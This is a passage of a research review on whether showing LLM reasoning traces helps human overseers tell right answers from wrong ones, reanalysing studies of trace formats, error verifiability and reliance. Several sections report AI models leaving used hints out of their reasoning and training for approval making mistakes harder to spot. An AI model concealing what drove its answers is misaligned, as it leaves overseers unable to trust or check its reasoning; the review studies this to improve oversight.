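In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six ways of organising a trace. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in each format, then planted one error in some of the traces. Fifty students looked for errors and later chose the format they found most helpful.

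| Format | Preferred by (of 50) | Flawed traces flagged | Error located once a step was named | Sound traces flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 |
| Plain step-by-step | 11 | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 |
| Majority vote of several traces | 0 | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 |
| Plan, then solution | 13 | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 |
| Series of smaller questions | 11 | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 |
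| Reusable template | 7 | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 |

With plain step-by-step traces, students located 95.5% of the errors and had a false alarm rate of 7.7%. With the most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, students located 57.1% and had a false alarm rate of 19.2%. Lim and colleagues conclude that the formats people like aren't the ones that help them check the work.

The counts support part of this conclusion. The two false alarm rates differ by only three responses, which could easily be chance. The gap in locating errors is larger and less likely to be chance. But students noticed that something was wrong in at least 91% of flawed traces in every format, including the direct answers, so the format made little difference for an overseer who only has to accept or reject.

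The design probably made errors easier to notice than they would be for an overseer, who usually sees one trace. Each student saw the same problem in all six formats, some sound and some flawed, and could spot a wrong trace because it disagreed with the others. The students' preferences were also partly right. They most often chose the series of smaller questions as the best format for locating errors, and it came second on that measure.

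The two studies are compatible, although one favours structure and the other favours plain text. Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and made it easier to follow a number from one step to the next. The more elaborate formats that Lim and colleagues tested often added material, such as a plan or an abstract template, which gave students more to read and more places to suspect an error.

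### Measuring whether errors show

A display can't reveal an error if the text contains no sign of it. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure called error verifiability for how well a model's justifications let a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. A rater first judges each answer without its justification. The researchers then sort the answers into four groups and find the share in each that the rater judges correctly with the justification:

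- V₁: wrong answers that had looked right
- V₂: wrong answers that the rater had already spotted
- V₃: right answers that had looked wrong
- V₄: right answers that the rater had already accepted

error verifiability = (V₁ + V₂ + V₃ + V₄) / 4

A rater who accepts everything gets 0, 0, 1 and 1, for a score of 0.5, even if the model is right 99% of the time. Plain accuracy would give this rater 99%.

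Zhu and colleagues used three AI models as raters and applied the measure to seven others. More accurate models tended to score lower. On grade-school maths, the small model Llama 3.1 8B was right 77.9% of the time and scored 0.80, while DeepSeek-V3 was right 95.9% of the time and scored 0.57. When a wrong answer had looked right at first, raters used the justification to catch the mistake 60% of the time for Llama and 7% of the time for DeepSeek.

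This pattern is worrying, but it rests on few errors, because DeepSeek got only about 4% of the answers to 200 questions wrong. A strong model's remaining mistakes are also likely to be on harder questions, where anyone's errors would be hard to see. Llama 4 Maverick was an exception on competition maths, where it was right 90.3% of the time and had the highest score of all, 0.83.

The paper also concludes that training improves accuracy but leaves verifiability flat or worse. Its figures are more favourable. The researchers followed two models through training, and both finished with verifiability scores 0.05 to 0.13 higher than they started with on all four tests. After the first stage of fine-tuning, when the models began to learn from preferences between answers, scores fell only on grade-school maths. For one model, the share of deceptive wrong answers that raters caught fell from 72%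 to 60% at that point, which fits the concern that training for approval hides mistakes.

The only human participants were nineteen undergraduates in a small check of the method. They judged competition maths answers, half of them wrong, with about three minutes for each. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw a justification, a difference of about four judgements in 150. This is roughly the result to expect under the cost-benefit account, since the students could evidently judge most answers without help.

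Zhu and colleagues also tried to improve the justifications by rewriting them as numbered steps, in a formal style, or more concisely. These changes lowered scores on grade-school maths and had mixed effects elsewhere. Adding information worked better. Maths scores rose by 0.02 to 0.08 when a model compared the solution with its other attempts and noted any disagreements, and scores on factual questions rose by 0.03 to 0.09 when a stronger model marked doubtful claims. Layout may matter more to people than to the AI raters in this experiment, because it saves people effort that an AI doesn't need to make.

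### A sound trace and a right answer

The main objection to this view is that a person can check a trace thoroughly and still learn little about the answer. The trace may leave out what determined the answer, or the answer may be right for reasons unrelated to the steps in the trace.

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, added hints to multiple-choice questions and checked whether they appeared in the reasoning of 11 AI models. Every hint pointed to a wrong option, for example by stating that a user who is usually correct believed it. In 1,908 ordinary trials, the hint appeared in the models' reasoning only 20.7% of the time. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference (21.8%).

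Mehta counted silence about a hint whether or not the hint had changed the answer, and a model that ignores a hint has no need to mention it, so the result doesn't show that traces conceal four influences out of five. When asked afterwards, the models nearly always said they had noticed the hint, but the question's wording tended to encourage a yes. In a related test, models told to report hints did so for 68.2% of questions that contained none. Yanda Chen and colleagues provide better evidence in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which reports that models often fail to mention hints they have demonstrably used.

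An omission of this kind is harmless if the trace contains a complete argument for the answer. In the triangle problem, the overseer doesn't need to know about the false hint, because she can see that 5, 12 and 13 don't add up to 32. Likewise, how a model found a proof doesn't affect whether the proof is valid. The omission matters when the steps leave room for judgement. Suppose a model recommends a job candidate because the user seemed to favour him, then lists his real strengths. Every statement in the trace may be true, and checking them won't show the overseer that the model would have praised another candidate just as readily if the user had seemed to favour that one.

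*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) studied right answers that come with faulty reasoning. The researchers trained small models on artificial maths problems for which a program could check every step. The training examples contained only valid traces of up to 15 operations, and they then tested the models on longer problems.

| Operations in the problem | Right answers, of 4,096 | Right answers with an invalid trace |
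|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 (0.5%) |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 (7.5%) |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 (31.6%) |

On the longest problems, just over half of these invalid traces had correct arithmetic and no undefined terms. An overseer would have to compare these traces with the problem to find their faults, which were usually steps that used the wrong quantity.

In another experiment, the researchers scrambled the first 30% of the sentences in each training trace. Models trained this way wrote partly unreadable traces but still solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, while models trained to answer without a trace solved 25%. Reasoning text can therefore help a model find the answer without giving a reader a valid argument for it. These models were thousands of times smaller than commercial ones, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against assuming that commercial models behave the same way. The experiment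 still shows that traces can be reliable on familiar problems and much less reliable on harder ones, even when nothing in the training rewards concealment.

### How far a clean check should move an overseer

Finding a flaw is strong evidence against an answer, but it isn't proof. The counts from Puduppully and colleagues give a rough idea of how strong the evidence is, if we assume that every wrong answer in their tests also had an invalid trace. That is likely, given how strict the checks were. Among answers with invalid traces, 20 of 69 were then right on the 15-operation problems and 750 of 2,470 on the 23-operation ones, or about 30% in both cases. When an overseer finds a faulty step, their confidence should therefore fall from 99% to about 30% on the familiar problems, and from 58% to about 30% on the hardest ones.

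Finding no flaw can be much weaker evidence. Let s be the share of the model's wrong answers whose traces contain no flaw the overseer could find. She will pass those traces as readily as she passes the traces of right answers, so the likelihood ratio for a clean check has a ceiling:

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / s

If s is 10%, a clean check can raise her confidence from 70% to at most 96%. If s is 50%, her confidence should rise to no more than 82%, however carefully she has read.

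The right value of s depends on the task and on how much she has checked. It is close to zero for a short calculation if she compares each step with the problem, because a wrong total has to come from a wrong step. It is higher if she only skims the trace, because she can't find flaws in the parts she skipped. It may be highest for recommendations and predictions, where a model can support a wrong answer with true statements. An overseer who has found traces reliable on sums would be wrong to give the same weight to a trace that recommends a job candidate.

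## Whether reasoning traces change the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones

To find out whether reasoning traces help people find errors or merely persuade them, researchers have to show some people only the AI's answer and others the trace as well, then compare how often each group accepts right and wrong answers. Most studies of traces omit part of this design. For example, Park and colleagues showed everyone a trace, and Lim and colleagues planted errors in sound traces instead of using the model's own mistakes.

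### Science problems that people couldn't check

In a May 2026 experiment, people recruited online judged an AI's answers to physics, chemistry and maths problems from India's entrance exam for engineering colleges. Most people can't solve these problems, and the participants had no expertise in the subjects. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

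About 25 people saw each of five versions. One group saw only the answer, a second also saw the full trace, and a third saw the answer with a summary of the trace. A fourth group saw a one-sided explanation from a model that the researchers had told to explain why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't. The fifth group saw a two-sided explanation, with reasons the answer might be right and reasons it might be wrong.

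One problem asked for the value of an integral, and the AI correctly answered π²/4 − 2. In the two-sided version, the case against this answer listed mistakes someone might make, such as a sign error that would give π²/4 + 2, but the AI had made none of them.

The table adds discrimination (d') and the acceptance threshold (c) to the paper's acceptance rates.

| Version | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
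|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Trace summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

People who saw the full trace accepted 14.6 points more of the right answers than people who saw no explanation, and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones therefore improved slightly more than it did with the two-sided explanation. These figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that traces are "persuasive but not informative" and that only the two-sided explanation helped. The researchers also treat the 54% wrongful acceptance rate as a harm done by traces, but the rate was just as high among people who saw no explanation.

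The two-sided group and the people who saw the summary both accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than the answer-only group, although the paper states that only the two-sided group did both.

The trace made people readier to accept answers in general, while the two-sided explanation left the acceptance threshold, c, unchanged. If accepting a wrong answer is much worse than a needless recheck, an overseer would therefore prefer the two-sided explanation, even though d' is about the same for both.

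### How much 25 people can show

With groups this small, chance could account for most of these differences. The standard error of d' is approximately

SE(d') = √( H(1 − H) / (n × φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F) / (n × φ(z(F))²) )

where H and F are the shares of right and wrong answers accepted, n is the number of judgements behind each share, and φ is the height of the bell curve at that point. Here n is about 100, because each of about 25 people judged four right answers and four wrong ones. The standard error is then 0.18 for the answer-only group and 0.19 for the full-trace group.

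The difference in d' between those groups is 0.41, with a standard error of 0.26 and a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.92, so traces may have done nothing for discrimination or improved it a great deal. The evidence for the persuasion view is also inconclusive, since the fall of 0.20 in c has a standard error of 0.13. For wrong answers alone, the interval for the change in acceptance runs from a 14-point decrease to a 14-point increase.

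Even these intervals are too narrow, because they are calculated as if every judgement were independent. Each person judged eight problems, four of which were the same for everyone. The clearest effect of the trace is the rise in acceptance of right answers, and it is only a little over two standard errors.

### People who already knew the answer

Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they knew the answer immediately, might solve the problem given more time, or couldn't solve it. The table shows how often they then judged the AI's answer correctly. The numbers of judgements, in brackets, are calculated from the paper's percentages.

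| Version | Knew the answer | Might solve it | Couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% (35) | 47.4% (97) | 46.7% (60) |
| Trace summary | 79.2% (24) | 51.8% (83) | 57.0% (93) |
| Full trace | 63.6% (11) | 61.7% (94) | 58.9% (95) |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% (13) | 61.0% (105) | 51.2% (82) |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% (13) | 64.0% (89) | 56.7% (90) |

The researchers infer that people who know the answer do best without an explanation, while those who might solve the problem do best with a two-sided one. The first column is weak evidence, since its figure for the full trace is based on 11 judgements.

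A more serious problem is that the answer-only group knew more to begin with. The bracketed numbers show that people in that group said they knew the answer in 35 of 192 cases, compared with 11 of 200 in the full-trace group. The explanations can't have caused this difference, because participants hadn't seen them yet. The difference makes every explanation look less useful than it was.

Leaving out the problems that people said they knew gives a better comparison. On the rest, the answer-only group accepted 52% of right answers and 58% of wrong ones, while the full-trace group accepted 74% of right answers and 53% of wrong ones. The difference in d' grows to 0.72 (standard error 0.28). Part of this is probably luck, because the answer-only group did slightly worse than chance. The comparison was also unplanned. Still, it is the best evidence in this experiment that traces helped people tell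 right answers from wrong ones, and it points the opposite way from the paper's conclusion.

### Explanations that seemed helpful

After each problem, everyone who had seen an explanation said whether it had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations and 56.5% of the full traces. Yet the model that wrote the one-sided explanations was given only the problem and the answer, so it had no information about how the AI had reached that answer.

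The paper reports accuracy separately for helpful and unhelpful explanations. Its percentages are precise enough for readers to calculate how often people accepted right and wrong answers in each case.

| Version | Found helpful (right answers, wrong answers) | Accepted when helpful (right, wrong) | Accepted when unhelpful (right, wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace summary | 66%, 62% | 83%, 71% | 32%, 18% |
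| Full trace | 62%, 51% | 89%, 84% | 53%, 22% |
| One-sided explanation | 84%, 82% | 79%, 60% | 50%, 50% |
| Two-sided explanation | 76%, 69% | 73%, 45% | 52%, 50% |

Khanna and colleagues assume that explanations seem about as good for wrong answers as for right ones. Judging by the first column, that looks almost exactly right for the one-sided explanations, although helpfulness isn't quite the same as persuasiveness. Traces were slightly more informative about whether the answer was right. A helpful trace was 1.2 times as likely to accompany a right answer as a wrong one, which should raise an overseer's confidence in the answer from 50% to 55%.

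People accepted 87% of the answers that came with a helpful trace, but this doesn't prove that they gave the trace too much weight. Someone who thinks each answer is 55% likely to be right should accept all of them if accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one. The researchers asked people to rate their confidence on a seven-point scale only after they had judged the answer, so there is no prior to compare it with.

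When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 84% of the wrong answers and barely distinguished them from the right ones. Most of the full-trace group's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones came from traces that people found unhelpful. Perhaps a raw trace sometimes shows that the model is guessing, because it includes the false starts and reversals that a tidy explanation leaves out. That would fit the view that explanations help when errors are visible. But people rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong. People also rated only 87 traces unhelpful.

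### Law school questions with a chatbot

A much larger experiment found no such benefit. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten logic questions of the kind used in the American law school admission test. Participants had to consult a chatbot before answering each question. The researchers chose the questions so that the chatbot got five right.

| Measure | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
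|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly, of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate of their score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Extra confidence when right, in points out of 100 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 4.7 |

The last row gives the gap between people's average confidence in their right answers and in their wrong ones. The gaps are small in all three groups and don't differ significantly. A second measure, the probability that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, gave the same result. It was 59% in the first two groups and 56% with full traces, where guessing would give 50%.

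Participants were judging their own final answers rather than the AI's, which is not the discrimination that d' measures. Someone might correctly see that the chatbot is wrong and then choose another wrong option.

Participants in every group also overestimated their scores. The error was largest among those who saw full traces, because they scored lower than the other groups but estimated their scores to be just as high.

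The drop in scores isn't clear evidence against traces, because the full-trace group differed in two other ways. It used a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, because OpenAI's GPT-5, which the other two groups used, doesn't reveal its raw traces. Both models got five questions right, but they may have made different mistakes or argued for them differently. The full-trace group was also the only one that had to press a button to see the chatbot's answer after the trace. Fernandes and colleagues argue that the button should have encouraged people to think for themselves, so it can't explain why they did worse. That is plausible but untested, and someone who never pressed the button would have missed the chatbot's right answers as well as its wrong ones.

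The comparison between the answer-only and summary groups avoids both problems. Their scores differed by 0.07 of a question, with a 95% interval from about −0.37 to 0.22, so the summaries had little effect on accuracy. They may still have changed how often participants accepted the chatbot's answers, because gains on its right answers could have offset losses on its wrong ones.

The low score with full traces is ambiguous in the same way. People may have accepted more of the chatbot's wrong answers or fewer of its right ones, and the paper doesn't report the two separately. Participants' own accounts favour the first explanation, since 35% of the full-trace group said they mostly took their answers from the chatbot, compared with 28% of the summary group. Copying the chatbot every time gives a score of exactly five, so more copying would lower an average of six.

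In an earlier workshop paper with the same main title, Fernandes, Kosch and colleagues (2026) suggested that a full trace may overload readers, give them a false sense of understanding, or anchor them to the model's conclusion before they reach it. Any of these could explain why a longer trace might lead to more copying. About 10% of the full-trace group complained that the text was too long or confusing, and one person asked the chatbot to "dumb it down". But average ratings of mental workload were nearly the same in all three groups, which counts against overload unless people coped by skimming.

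Vasconcelos and colleagues' cost-benefit account says that explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking easier. By that account, a long trace that takes more work to check than the question itself shouldn't help, and in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment it didn't. They also present this result as evidence against the account, which they wrongly take to predict less overreliance when explanations take more effort.

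Breaking the trace into steps may not help people tell right answers from wrong ones either. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026), 80 people judged four AI answers to school maths problems, two of them wrong. Some saw an ordinary trace, and others saw self-contained steps with clickable links between them. People rated the structured version as more useful, but they judged 62% of the answers correctly with it and 68% with the ordinary trace, a difference that isn't significant.

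In Schröppel's experiment, only 13 of the 37 people with structured traces, and 24 of the 43 with ordinary ones, correctly spotted a mistake in either of the two wrong answers. The structured traces were about three times as long, which may have cancelled out any benefit from the layout. No group saw only the answers, so the experiment can't show whether either kind of trace was better than none.

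### Hiring with information the AI lacked

An overseer often knows something that the AI doesn't, such as how a job candidate came across in an interview. She should then overrule the AI more often, even if its reasoning is sound given the information it has. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether seeing the AI's reasoning makes overruling it harder in such cases.

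In their experiment, 752 people decided whether to hire fictional candidates, using ten past decisions as a guide. For the first 20 candidates, they and the AI both saw scores for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a score for personality fit, which mattered more than either of the others, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have it. Participants made a decision alone, saw the AI's recommendation, and decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision.

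| Measure | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, extra information | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra information (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Reasoning made people agree with the AI more often, and its effect seemed larger in the second half, when they had information that the AI lacked. Much of that apparent increase arises because agreement was already close to 90% in the first half and had little room to rise. Extensive reasoning multiplied the odds of agreement by about 1.24 in the first half and 1.31 in the second. This is close to the constant push towards the AI's answer that Khanna and colleagues assume in their model. A push of the same strength does more harm when the overseer has better grounds for disagreeing.

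The claim that reasoning "crowds out" what people know is based on smaller gains in accuracy. People shown extensive reasoning gained 3.2 points less from the personality score than people shown no reasoning. However, the gain is the difference in accuracy between the two halves of the experiment, and Chen and colleagues note that showing reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half. Some of the shortfall may come from this higher starting accuracy rather than from worse use of the extra information. Everyone still benefited a great deal from that information and agreed with the AI less once they had it.

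The reasoning participants saw was also more one-sided than a raw trace. The researchers took traces from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and had a model rewrite them. For the extensive version, they asked for three reasons supporting the final decision, written as if someone were working it out. In one example, the AI rejected a candidate with an education score of 1 and an experience score of 3. The brief version cited a better educated person with the same experience whom the company had turned down. It left out a past hire with even less experience, whom the extensive version did mention. The experiment is therefore better evidence about polished summaries than about raw traces, which might have shown more of the model's doubts.

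### What this means for wrongful acceptance

Of these three experiments, only the one with science problems measured how often people accepted wrong answers. The wrongful acceptance rate was 54.3% across its three one-sided versions combined (full traces, summaries and one-sided explanations), compared with 54.2% for the answer alone. The interval around that difference extends about 11 points either way, so a harm as large as the five-point loss that Khanna and colleagues found when the advice was wrong is well within that range.

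The hiring experiment gives some reason to suspect that reasoning traces make people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Once people had more information than the AI, those who saw its reasoning agreed with it about four percentage points more often and benefited less from their extra information. Some of that extra agreement was probably with wrong recommendations, but Chen and colleagues don't separate these from the right ones. In the law school experiment, full traces may have led people to accept more wrong answers, but a different model and a button could explain the results equally well.

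Together, the three studies make it likely that reasoning raises people's trust in the AI or their agreement with it. They don't establish that reasoning leads people to accept more wrong answers, and they give no good reason to think it leads them to accept fewer. Removing the reasoning wouldn't make overseers reliable, since people who saw only the answers to the science problems still accepted more than half of the wrong ones.

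## Who is affected most, and under what conditions

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians working with AI advice. Of the 13 that tested whether explanations improved the clinicians' performance, five found that they did, six found no effect, and two found that they made it worse. Some of this variation may come from the kind of explanation, the person reading it, or the conditions they work under.

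To show that a condition changes the effect of explanations, researchers have to vary both the condition and the explanation in the same study, for instance by giving some novices and some experts a bare answer and the rest an answer with a trace. Few have done so. Most studies gave everyone the same kind of advice, so they show only what makes people rely on AI in general.

### Length

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people to judge 15 GPT-5 answers to questions from a critical thinking test. Each answer had a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. In seven, the researchers had made the conclusion wrong but left the analysis intact, so a careful reader could have noticed that the conclusion didn't follow. The researchers later sorted the answers into thirds by length. The table gives their estimates, with d' added.

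| Length | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 72% | 76% | −0.12 |
| Medium | 81% | 46% | 0.99 |
| Long | 80% | 69% | 0.32 |

Answer length seems to have changed how well participants told right answers from wrong ones, but there were only seven wrong answers, or two or three for each length. Friedman and colleagues didn't write short and long versions of the same answer, so the medium-length ones may have contained the errors that were easiest to spot. Even the longest answer had only 150 words, far fewer than most reasoning traces.

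### Certainty and timing

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, showed 68 people a model's answers to six factual questions, along with its reasoning. The reasoning ended with a sentence expressing confidence, one expressing doubt, or neither. People accepted 96% of the answers after a confident sentence, 91% after neither, and 84% after a doubtful one.

The researchers paired each kind of sentence equally often with sound and flawed reasoning, so readers could not judge the quality of the reasoning from its wording. Confident wording still made people more willing to accept answers, much as it led Park and colleagues' participants to flag fewer errors.

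The study doesn't show whether confident wording leads people to accept more wrong answers. Participants accepted 86% of answers with flawed reasoning, but some of those answers were correct. In the paper's example, the model correctly answers that Miami isn't on the West Coast, although its reasoning places Miami in California.

The timing of the reasoning made no significant difference to how often people accepted answers. They accepted 89% of answers when the reasoning appeared immediately, 95% when it appeared after a short delay, and 88% when they had to press a button to see it. With about 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

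### Style of explanation

In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) asked 274 people to identify birds in 12 photographs, first alone and then with an AI that was right about seven of them. Some saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw highlighting on the parts of the photograph that most influenced that answer, two similar photographs from the AI's training data, or both.

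| Explanation | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 89% |
| Highlighting | 33% | 84% |
| Similar photographs | 49% | 79% |
| Both | 50% | 73% |

Similar photographs made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. No explanation style made people more accurate than the AI's answer alone did. The rise in harmful switching was statistically significant when Casolin and colleagues combined the two groups that saw similar photographs. The rise in helpful switching was clear only when compared with highlighting.

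Written explanations have had mixed effects. In an exploratory analysis in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), they increased reliance on the AI mostly when it was wrong. But in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which also varied the format of the advice, people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

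*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result for step-by-step reasoning. In the study, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from a medical journal, some without help and others with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). The table shows how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, with ranges that cover cases where its explanation was sound and cases where it wasn't.

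| GPT-4's output | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot the model's mistakes. It did much better than the ranked list, but no better than a diagnosis with little or no explanation. As with the science problems, people who saw the reasoning accepted more right answers and about as many wrong ones.

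GPT-4 was also right in 16 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave a plain diagnosis, which accounts for some of the difference in accuracy. When the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 did equally well in every format, they found no significant benefit from the reasoning. The ranked lists and the step-by-step reasoning were of similar length (209 and 189 words on average), so length alone can't explain why doctors followed one much more often than the other when it was wrong.

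Cited sources can also be persuasive. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied 46 dermatology physicians who answered questions alone and then saw an AI's answer with citations. When physicians had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought at least one did.

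It made sense for the physicians to take the sources into account. Of the answers that most raters thought a source supported, 93% were right, compared with 66% of the others. On these figures, apparent support should nearly double the odds that an answer is right. But Chanda and colleagues didn't vary the support themselves, and the wrong answers that seemed best supported may also have been the most plausible, in which case the physicians might have changed their minds even without citations.

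### Experience

Less experienced readers of medical scans are usually more likely to follow wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, 25% among moderately experienced ones, and 46% among very experienced ones.

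*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar pattern among nine readers of brain scans. When an AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. It fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. Each figure comes from only 30 readings.

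Experts may resist wrong advice because they are better at recognising it or because they resist all advice. Some evidence supports each explanation. According to *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), earlier research found that experienced radiologists also ignore correct advice more often, especially when it contradicts their first diagnosis. This suggests that they require more convincing before they accept any advice.

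A radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, is more consistent with a difference in how well people tell correct AI feedback from wrong feedback. Correct feedback raised students' accuracy by 13.0 points, about the same as for all participants (13.4), but wrong feedback lowered it by 9.6 points, compared with 4.8 for all participants.

The effect of experience varies across studies. In Jackson and colleagues' review, ten studies examined how clinicians acted on AI advice. Five found that experts followed it less, and the other five found no clear relationship with expertise. In *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (2026), three junior radiologists followed wrong advice only 9.8% of the time on average.

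The task may matter as much as the person's experience. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was weak or absent in studies where experts did a task from their own job. It was more common in studies where online workers judged things they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend.

This evidence does not show that explanations mislead novices more than bare advice does. In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, explanations of wrong advice reduced accuracy more among the stronger medical students, partly because they were more accurate to begin with. In the bird experiment, the effects of similar photographs appeared only among the more able participants, though the evidence was weak. People who already know the answer may have little use for a reasoning trace, but very few people in the science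 experiment already knew it.

### Attitude to AI

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' greenhouse gas tables. The workers saw no explanations. Among the 1,230 who had answered questions about their attitudes to AI and automation a week earlier, those with less favourable attitudes flagged more figures, both correct and incorrect ones, and were more accurate overall.

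Four of the seven figures that the researchers scored were wrong, so flagging more of them tended to raise a person's accuracy even if that person was no better at telling wrong figures from right ones. The sceptics' advantage could therefore reflect a higher threshold for accepting a figure, and it might disappear if only one figure in a hundred were wrong.

Attitude predicts reliance in other studies too. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on the AI agreed with its advice more often (correlation 0.43) and made somewhat more use of its explanations (0.26). But these correlations don't show that changing someone's attitude would change their decisions. In a small mammography experiment, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, researchers tried to influence radiologists' attitudes beforehand and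 found no significant difference between the groups.

### Pay and effort

Paying for accuracy has had different effects in different tasks. When Vasconcelos and colleagues offered 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze, people accepted fewer wrong exits. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, but the offer made no meaningful difference.

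The bonus was small and most people had no chance of getting it. Many participants may also have lacked the knowledge to do better. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those they could spot only if they understood the reporting rules. Extra effort helps with checking a route through a maze, which almost anyone can do given time, but it doesn't help an overseer who wouldn't recognise the error.

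Whether rejecting an answer creates extra work also matters. Half of Beck and colleagues' participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they flagged one as wrong. They flagged fewer wrong figures than the other participants, but also fewer right ones, which suggests a lower threshold for accepting a figure.

### Time pressure and fatigue

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI. The AI's estimate came with example images and markings on the cells it had detected. In each round, the experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

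The countdown increased the experts' reliance on the AI from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 0 means ignoring its estimate and 1 means adopting it. But it didn't increase harmful reversals, in which an expert moved from the right side of a clinical cut-off to the wrong side with the AI. There were 19 in 280 readings with the countdown and 19 in 280 without it.

Under time pressure, the harmful reversals were an average of 28 percentage points from the truth, compared with 19 without it, but this comparison is based on few cases. Some reversals may reflect ordinary inconsistency between readings two weeks apart. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

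Rosbach and colleagues always showed the explanation with the AI's estimate, so they couldn't test whether time pressure changes the effect of explanations. Time pressure would probably make a long reasoning trace lose more of its usefulness than a few marked cells would, because an overseer in a hurry may read only the trace's conclusion.

No experiment on explanations appears to have varied how tired people were. Beck and colleagues' participants spent 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each of the rest, but they may have sped up because of practice rather than tiredness.

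### When errors are rare

In most of these experiments, between a quarter and a half of the AI's answers were wrong. An overseer at work might see one error in a hundred answers, and research on visual search suggests that people miss a larger share of errors when they are that rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that the targets in cancer screening and airport baggage checks appear in well under 1% of cases.

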